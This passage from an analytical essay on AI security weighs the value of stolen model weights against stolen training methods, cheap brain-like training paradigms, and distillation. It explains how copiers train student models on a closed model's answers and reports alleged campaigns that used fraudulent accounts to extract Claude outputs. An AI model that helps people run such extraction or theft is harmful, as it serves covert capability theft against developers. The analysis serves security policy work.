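A stolen method is useful only to someone who can implement it. A thief who lacks the means may have to sell it to someone better equipped, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The worked example accounts for a shortage of chips by giving the thief a tenth of the leader's compute. But it assumes that a method worth a factor of 3 to the leader is worth the same to everyone, which probably overstates its value to the thief.

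Some methods bring large gains only in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ calculations. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design that uses only part of the network for each token might save a tenth of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

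Suppose the stolen methods in the example were worth only a factor of 2 at the thief's scale. The thief's models would then be a factor of 15 behind the leader's, and stolen weights would beat stolen methods for 12 months instead of 10. The difference is modest because the thief still has a lot of compute, a tenth of the leader's. For a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute, stolen methods could lose much more of their value.

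Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public model design and public dataset from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ calculations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make huge training runs possible. A small group without 100,000 chips gains little from that benefit.

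These experiments used only public material, so they also show how much an outsider can gain without stealing anything. Even for a small model, progress from public methods was about 1.9-fold a year. A thief who steals secret methods gains only what public material doesn't already provide.

### Capabilities that stay dangerous

This section has so far measured value against newer models, which is the comparison that matters to a competitor. But as Nevo pointed out, a dangerous model doesn't become less useful to someone planning an attack once a better one exists.

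For this kind of thief, what counts is how soon each route leads to the dangerous capability. Suppose the leader's newest model is the first to have it. Using the figures above, a thief would get it:

- immediately, by stealing the weights
- after about seven months, by downloading an open-weight model
- after about 10 months, by training a model with stolen methods and a tenth of the leader's compute
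- after about 15 months, by training one with its own methods and the same compute

A criminal group that can't train frontier models has only the first two routes. Guarding the weights therefore delays the group by about seven months, while guarding the methods doesn't delay it. A rival developer can also get a model sooner by downloading it than by either kind of training.

A seven-month delay helps if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that the model can find. Some weaknesses take far longer to repair, and for those the delay only postpones the harm. Weight security could delay the group much longer if open-weight developers withheld models with such a capability, because the group would then have no free substitute to wait for.

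This strengthens the case for guarding weights, but only for models that cross such a threshold before any open-weight model does. A frontier model that is slightly better at everything, but doesn't enable some new kind of harm, mostly interests competitors, and its stolen weights lose value to them as quickly as before.

### Stealing a model that does AI research

The worked example doesn't fit a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to invent new methods and do more than keep pace. Aschenbrenner said he worried most that China would steal such a model just as AI research began to speed itself up, then automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. AI companies already report that their models speed up internal research, though people still do part of the work.

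Tadepalli's model of AI research makes it possible to estimate what the theft would be worth. Research consists of many tasks, all of which are needed. People can do any of them, and AI can do a share α. Research output, R, depends on that share, on the number of human researchers L, and on the amount of AI labour X, counted in equivalents of one researcher. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can stand in for another, it is:

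R = [α^1.64 × X^−0.64 + (1 − α)^1.64 × L^−0.64]^−1.56

This holds as long as AI labour is plentiful relative to the tasks it can do. When AI labour is scarce, people also do some of those tasks, and output is L + X.

Suppose the stolen model can do 80 per cent of research tasks, and the leader and the thief employ the same number of researchers (L = 1). The leader's chips can run AI labour equal to ten times its human staff. The thief has a tenth of the chips, so it can run AI labour equal to its human staff. The model then raises the leader's research output from 1 to 9.9, but the thief's only from 1 to 2.

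Doubling its research output would be valuable to a thief, and an ordinary stolen model could hardly achieve that. But the thief would still have only a fifth of the leader's output, so the leader would pull further ahead. The United States would lose its lead only if the thief had comparable computing power. Aschenbrenner expects that China could outbuild the United States in data centres, in which case the danger is as great as he suggests. Tadepalli's calculation also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of them would hold a thief back further.

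The larger worry is that progress could become self-sustaining, with each round of improvements making the next possible even if the number of chips and researchers stays the same. In Tadepalli's model, this happens only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough that human labour doesn't limit progress, and each doubling of past research effort at least doubles the amount of research that a given number of chips can do.

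Tadepalli estimates that the first condition holds comfortably and the second only just, at 1.07 against a required 1. Both hold in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49 per cent probability, because the inputs are too poorly known and are based on past data.

Neither condition depends on how many chips the researchers have. A thief with few chips would start more slowly than the leader, but it could still start its own acceleration if both conditions held. It would probably remain behind the leader while producing new methods and models that its victim could not control. The stolen weights would therefore still matter long after better models had replaced them.

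Faster progress in methods usually makes an ordinary stolen model obsolete sooner, but it has the opposite effect on a stolen model that can automate research. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress becomes self-sustaining in none of the runs where efficiency improves most slowly and in 85 per cent of those where it improves fastest. A developer whose model can automate research therefore can't rely on rapid progress to make a theft harmless.

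## What weight security protects if training becomes cheap

So far, stolen weights have been valuable because most thieves couldn't train an equally good model themselves, or would need many months to do it. That could change if someone discovered a new kind of AI that can reach high capability with a few chips. Anyone who knew the method could then train a model for less than it costs to steal one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects something close to this.

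### A brain-like algorithm on a few chips

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models will never independently carry out long, ambitious projects such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, probably in 5 to 25 years, and thinks it will need very little computing power.

Byrnes starts from the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The genome is small, so the design must be fairly simple. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.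 This assumes that the cortex works as he describes, and that language models won't reach the same level first. He doesn't argue for the second assumption in the post, and says events should settle it quite soon.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could still be undiscovered despite how much money it would make, because a simple solution can elude everyone for decades. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. He expects people to find the algorithm, with language models helping only as ordinary programming tools do. If AI systems find it instead, the developers who can run the most of them may get it first.

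Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could be trained from scratch, and run at human speed, on about one gaming graphics chip. In practice, he expects researchers to train it on something like ten Nvidia H100 chips for a couple of weeks. That comes to about 3,360 chip-hours, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Training Grok 4 took about 73,000 times as many chip-hours.

The estimate draws on an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, in which Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a machine would need. This assumes programmers can make the algorithm run about as efficiently on chips as it does in the brain. He also discusses the view that the first human-level systems will need the world's biggest clusters just to reach that level, even if later systems become more efficient.

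Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people in essentially every field) will take 0 to 30 person-years of work and no more than about two years. Language models acquire skills early by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting it to human level would be hard, but going further would take little extra effort if no stubborn bottleneck remained at that point.

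Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to build an inefficient version first, perhaps combine it with language models, and run it on a huge cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that going beyond human level is so easy. He estimates from the record of Go-playing programs that getting from a skilled player's level to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

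If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous system of the new kind will be expensive to train, and guarding its weights could hold back everyone without a large cluster for a year or more. Byrnes expects no such period, because he thinks tens of thousands of groups could train superintelligence once they knew the method. He sees only one way to slow things down deliberately, which is for a group far in the lead to maintain "excellent secrecy on the algorithms" while it tests its system carefully, and he thinks this would gain months at best.

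### Sutskever and Sutton on learning efficiency

Two prominent researchers have founded companies on the belief that AI needs a better way of learning. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he suggested that one possible reason for the human advantage is that emotions help people judge what is worth doing.

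Sutskever, however, is trying to do this with more than a few chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that his company has raised $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that it gained access to Nvidia's latest systems in July 2026. That fits Greenblatt's expectation that a new approach will first appear on large clusters.

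Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is closer to Byrnes on cost. In 2026 he and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab. In his announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said the field needed "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

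The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Sutton and Javed's method, which gives credit only to signals that help predict something and learns from each moment of experience without storing it. Standard training adjusts all the weights in response to each error, so the network absorbs random noise along with real patterns. Oak Lab says the new method takes orders of magnitude less compute. In its tests, the method learned a real pattern that standard training failed to separate from the noise, but this falls far short of producing a capable agent.

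Even if Sutton succeeds, making a capable agent might not be cheap. In the *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode *Richard Sutton*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises Sutton's view, which he says implies that an agent would learn on the job, with no separate training phase. A newcomer with the algorithm would then still have to give its agent the necessary experience, and might prefer to steal an agent that already had it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly points out that a teenager can learn to drive in 30 hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning about the world. Byrnes avoids this difficulty by assuming that many copies could learn in parallel and compress those decades into weeks.

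### How cheaper training helps small and large developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens when training becomes cheaper for everyone. The performance a developer can reach depends on how much it invests in compute, i:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better methods. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. As a result, the developers with the most compute stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

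Suppose a new method cuts the cost of training a model with some dangerous capability from $200 million to $200,000, and saves the same proportion at every scale. The table shows what three developers can train, measured by what an equally good model would cost with the old method.

| Training budget | Best model before the new method | Best model with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200 million |
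| $2 million | $2 million | $2 billion |
| $200 million | $200 million | $200 billion |

All three developers now have the dangerous capability. The largest still has the best model, and the others can't afford to train anything like it, so its new weights are worth guarding. But guarding the weights of the old $200 million model no longer keeps the capability from anyone who knows the method.

Someone who knows the cheaper training method has little reason to steal the old model. When training cost $200 million, a $10 million operation to steal the weights would have saved $190 million. Once an equivalent model costs $200,000 to train, the same operation would cost $9.8 million more than training one. Even a criminal group that spent only $1 million on the theft would spend $800,000 more than it needed to.

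Someone who doesn't know the new method would still have to spend $200 million to train the model, so stealing the weights still saves them $190 million. Stealing the method would be better, because the thief could train an equivalent model for $200,000 and then spend more to train a stronger one. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, but if the method is secret, the developer with $200,000 in the table can get the capability only by learning the method or stealing the weights.

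The largest developer's lead is also less useful when extra performance adds little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten-digit recognition, which has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. A model that can help with an attack stays dangerous after the leader builds a better one. The leader can use its better model for defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers.

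Training costs have fallen nearly this far before, but over several years. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 language model cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a free project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. At the pace of that 600-fold fall, a thousandfold fall would take about seven and a half years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, and the remaining 12 or so to better algorithms and software.

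A thousandfold fall could happen faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the compute needed to match an existing capability, and its central estimate is a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold. If that rate continued, a thousandfold fall would take just over two years. But free open-weight models usually match a closed model within four to ten months, so thieves would seldom need to wait for training compute to fall that far. A sudden thousandfold fall would undermine weight security much more, because it would apply to capabilities that no free model yet had.

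### Past gains favoured developers with more compute

Language models have had no such sudden fall so far. The largest single gain came from the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared it with the older LSTM architecture by training small models of both kinds at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the difference was about 77-fold. A gain that size would cut the cost of the $200 million model to $2.6 million, which is still 13 times the cost in the example.

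The advantage also kept growing as developers built larger models. But the study's largest test models had only 29 million parameters, so its figures for frontier-scale runs depend on a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had found little sign of this pattern when it fitted equations to historical models. The direct comparison is better evidence because training runs grew over the same years as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate in historical data.

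*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of how this could work:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If better methods raise A from 100 to 1,000, the capability of a large developer with T = 1,000 rises tenfold, from 100,000 to 1 million. A small developer with T = 10 stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use even the old methods fully. A thief with equally little compute would therefore gain nothing by stealing the new methods.

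Real methods aren't that extreme, but compute seems to determine which companies lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and argues that smaller developers probably can't close a tenfold gap by being more efficient. Modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which could afford large experiments, even though smaller developers have strong reasons to find cheaper methods. Epoch AI allows that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change which companies lead. But OpenAI developed reasoning models, and a company with that much compute can also use a new method at the largest scale.

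A new paradigm might not follow this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large training runs because their own runs kept getting larger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that if different methods become useful at different scales, past gains may be a poor guide to future ones.

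In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports his view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best version of an approach. He expects a brain-like approach to mature even faster, because it wouldn't depend on collecting better data and each experiment would need little compute.

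These arguments make the historical record less decisive, but they don't show that a cheap new paradigm exists. The only working example is the brain, and nobody knows how to turn it into a program. Greenblatt's objection applies even if Byrnes is right about the brain, because an algorithm that eventually runs on a gaming chip could first appear in an inefficient form that only a large developer can afford.

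### When secrecy would still help

The recipe for GPT-2 is widely known and anyone with $73 can train an equivalent, so it would make no difference now if its weights had stayed secret. The same would be true of a dangerous model that took ten H100 chips to train, once its recipe was widely known, and Byrnes thinks it would be all but impossible to track so few chips. Forethought argues that limits on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed if new methods keep needing large runs, but such limits wouldn't stop a method that works on ten chips. Governments would then have to rely mainly on defences against the capability and on whatever warning they got before the recipe spread.

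If training is cheap but only one developer knows how to do it, the method is the main thing to guard, though it is unclear whether the developer could keep it secret. The model's weights would still need protection, because a thief could use them without knowing the method. They would also be easier to steal than today's. If the whole model fitted on a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, a thief would need 32 days to copy it out under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data, compared with 1,000 days for the 1-terabyte model in the earlier example. A model that kept learning in use would have to include its learning algorithm, so stealing a working copy could also reveal the method.

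A model could also be cheap to train but expensive to run. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train and each agent costs $18,000 a year to run, as in the earlier example. A thousand agents would cost $18 million a year, 90 times as much as training. If a state wanted to run agents on that scale, guarding the weights or the method would add little to what it had to spend on chips, and restricting its access to chips would hinder it more. A group that needed ten agents for a month would spend only $15,000 running them, so secrecy would still be its main obstacle. Chip restrictions would help less in Byrnes's scenario, since he expects each human-level system to need only about one gaming chip.

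Finally, the training method might be cheap to use but very expensive to find. Suppose a developer spent $5 billion on experiments, about what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, to find a method that trains a model for $200,000. A thief who took the method would avoid nearly all of that cost, while one who took only the weights would get one model and still have to repeat the search to build a better one. The weights would be worth no more than $200,000 to a rival that already knew the method.

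A rival might still repeat the search for much less than $5 billion by skipping ideas it knew had failed. The expense of testing methods that help only in large training runs keeps most outsiders from looking for them, but a method that works on ten chips is cheap to test.

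## Copying capability from a model's answers

A rival that has neither a developer's weights nor its methods can still buy the model's answers and train its own model on them. A cap on outgoing data can't prevent this, because it has to let answers through, and the training data needn't be large. One well-documented set of such data, which DeepSeek generated with its own R1 model, came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or some 17 gigabytes at four bytes a token. R1's weights would fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

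### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, rather than identifying it with the learned weights, as people tend to do. A second network, called the student, can then acquire the knowledge of the first, called the teacher, by learning the same mapping from the teacher's outputs, even if the student's size and weights are entirely different.

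Their method uses more than the teacher's final answer. A network that classifies pictures gives each possible label a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + …]

T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good network will rarely mistake for a garbage truck and even more rarely for a carrot. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.9, 0.09 and 0.0002 per cent, and the last two are too small to teach the student much. At a temperature of 5, the three probabilities become 75.7, 18.7 and 5.6 per cent, so the student also learns that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot.

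In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

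Customers of a closed model generally don't get the probabilities this method needs. They get text, so a copier trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + log p(token 3) + …]

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, given everything before it. The text reveals which token the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were, so each example carries less information. People now call this distillation too. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, thinks "synthetic data" describes it better, as he explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

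### How a copier builds a student

The copier first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student model will learn. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 804,745 examples, with about 395,000 in mathematics, 211,000 in coding, 21,000 in science and logic, and 178,000 general requests such as writing and factual questions. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, good prompts are now often the hardest part to obtain.

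The teacher then answers the prompts, preferably showing its intermediate working. DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, and the coding ones averaged 7,436.

Developers then filter the answers. DeepSeek had its model attempt each reasoning problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. It checked some with fixed rules and others by having a second model compare them with a known answer. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. A student model can therefore learn from examples that are more reliable than the teacher model's usual output.

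The copier then fine-tunes a base model on the remaining answers. DeepSeek used open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, so Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek left out for its students but used to train R1 itself. R1 made 16 attempts at each question, and the training program compared each attempt's score with those of the rest:

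advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If four attempts are right and score 1 while the other twelve score 0, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

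Copied answers can get a student past that obstacle. A student that solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 81 per cent, and reinforcement learning will usually have a successful attempt to reinforce.

### Why imitation used to disappoint

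*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether free models could match ChatGPT by copying its answers, as many people in the industry then thought they soon would. The study fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. The fine-tuned models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, models trained on a broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models.

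Copying a narrow skill worked much better. A student trained on about 6,000 synthetic factual question-and-answer pairs came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a better base model helped far more than additional copied data.

Reasoning models give a copier more to learn from than a chatbot's short replies, which show little of how to solve a mathematics problem. R1 may write thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, corrects a mistake and starts again, and a student model can learn to work the same way on new problems. Base models had also improved by 2025, and DeepSeek used 29 times as much data as the largest experiment in the 2023 study.

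However, the older finding about narrow skills still seems to hold. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, and its student models outperformed other models by much more in mathematics than in science.

### How much capability the student gains

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The six student models learned from R1. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

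| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
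| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91 per cent of its teacher's AIME score with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student beat GPT-4o easily in mathematics but trailed it by 16 points in both science and programming. Epoch AI says in its newsletter that it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad range of skills.

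Guo and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size. For a small model, copying a strong teacher worked better than trial and error and took less computation. They still thought that going beyond existing capabilities might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

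Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. That makes the results more relevant to closed models, whose customers also receive text. However, DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning. Developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning, so someone copying a closed model should expect smaller gains.

Copying on this scale is cheap. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $22,000, though a copier who discarded many wrong answers would pay several times that. One pass through the data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ calculations for the 32-billion-parameter student, by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need roughly 570 hours, which costs $900 to $1,700. Epoch AI estimates that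 training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, nearly 5,000 times as many. A small group can therefore afford to give an open-weight model a particular skill, provided it has good prompts and a teacher model that will answer them.

Competing with the best general models is much harder. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could let a developer approach the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin:

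- On the science test, DeepSeek's students did as well as models with several times more pretraining compute. On the mathematics test, the saving was a hundredfold or more.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for that case.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56 per cent of comparisons, but the smaller models do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts.

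In the earlier worked example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods a third as efficient was 15 months behind. A threefold saving from distillation would cut that to 10 months, the same as stealing all the leader's methods would, and a fivefold saving would cut it to eight. But stolen methods would also help the rival develop capabilities the leader doesn't have, whereas distillation mainly helps it reproduce what the leader already sells.

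### The campaigns against American models

Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies distilling competitors' models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had collected nearly 29 million more through 25,000 accounts.

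| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, an American technology policy group. That works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP warns that the counts are Anthropic's own and that nobody has independently verified them.

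Lambert estimates that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that basis, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make any difference to its next major model.

The MiniMax case also shows how quickly a copier can respond to a new release. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

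In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further than Anthropic had. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, called distillation "the core" of six Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". The six were the four Anthropic had named plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had cut the time and cost of training their own.

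Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 article, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, which AsiaOne carried. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. Another team used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several agents on programming problems.

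A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a Chinese team could pay once for an expensive answer and then train on it repeatedly. In the documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but doesn't tell companies to copy American models. Much of this activity produces small, specialised systems, so it is weaker evidence that distillation accounts for China's best general models.

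### Is distillation the main reason Chinese models are close behind?

The three agencies inferred that distillation was central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But collecting a lot of data doesn't prove that the data made the finished models much better. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and gave engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other reasons.

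Lambert thinks the effect is real but shrinking. He says copied answers matter mainly in fine-tuning and the training just before it, where they introduce a model to a way of reasoning or an unfamiliar subject. A long programme of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows. Reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share of the final performance, and it requires the student model to generate its own attempts. Generating them uses most of the computing power, so a company short of chips can't avoid that work by buying answers.

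Distillation can also fail. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after learning from a new teacher, and that the best teacher is sometimes smaller than the strongest available model. Some open-weight models may now be good enough to replace American models as teachers. If so, blocking access to Claude or GPT would have less effect each year.

Reasoning also seems able to develop without a teacher. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its base model had seen web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so the test wasn't perfectly clean. But they got a similar result with a smaller Qwen model released before o1, the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary fine-tuned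 version. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do, though that costs more than asking a model.

These arguments show that a well-equipped developer could manage without answers from American models, but not how much longer it would take. A teacher model can also still be useful when developers do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic says copiers also use Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Lambert replies that the volume was very small, and that using the strongest models as graders is too expensive to be common.

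SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. Several of the campaigns that the agencies describe took place during that later period, and distillation may have kept the gap from growing further.

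Some details of the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile with the release dates. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed. DeepSeek updated both models later in 2025, which could explain some of the mismatch. But the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could still have copied older models, as OpenAI alleges, but the list is poor evidence about how it made the original R1.

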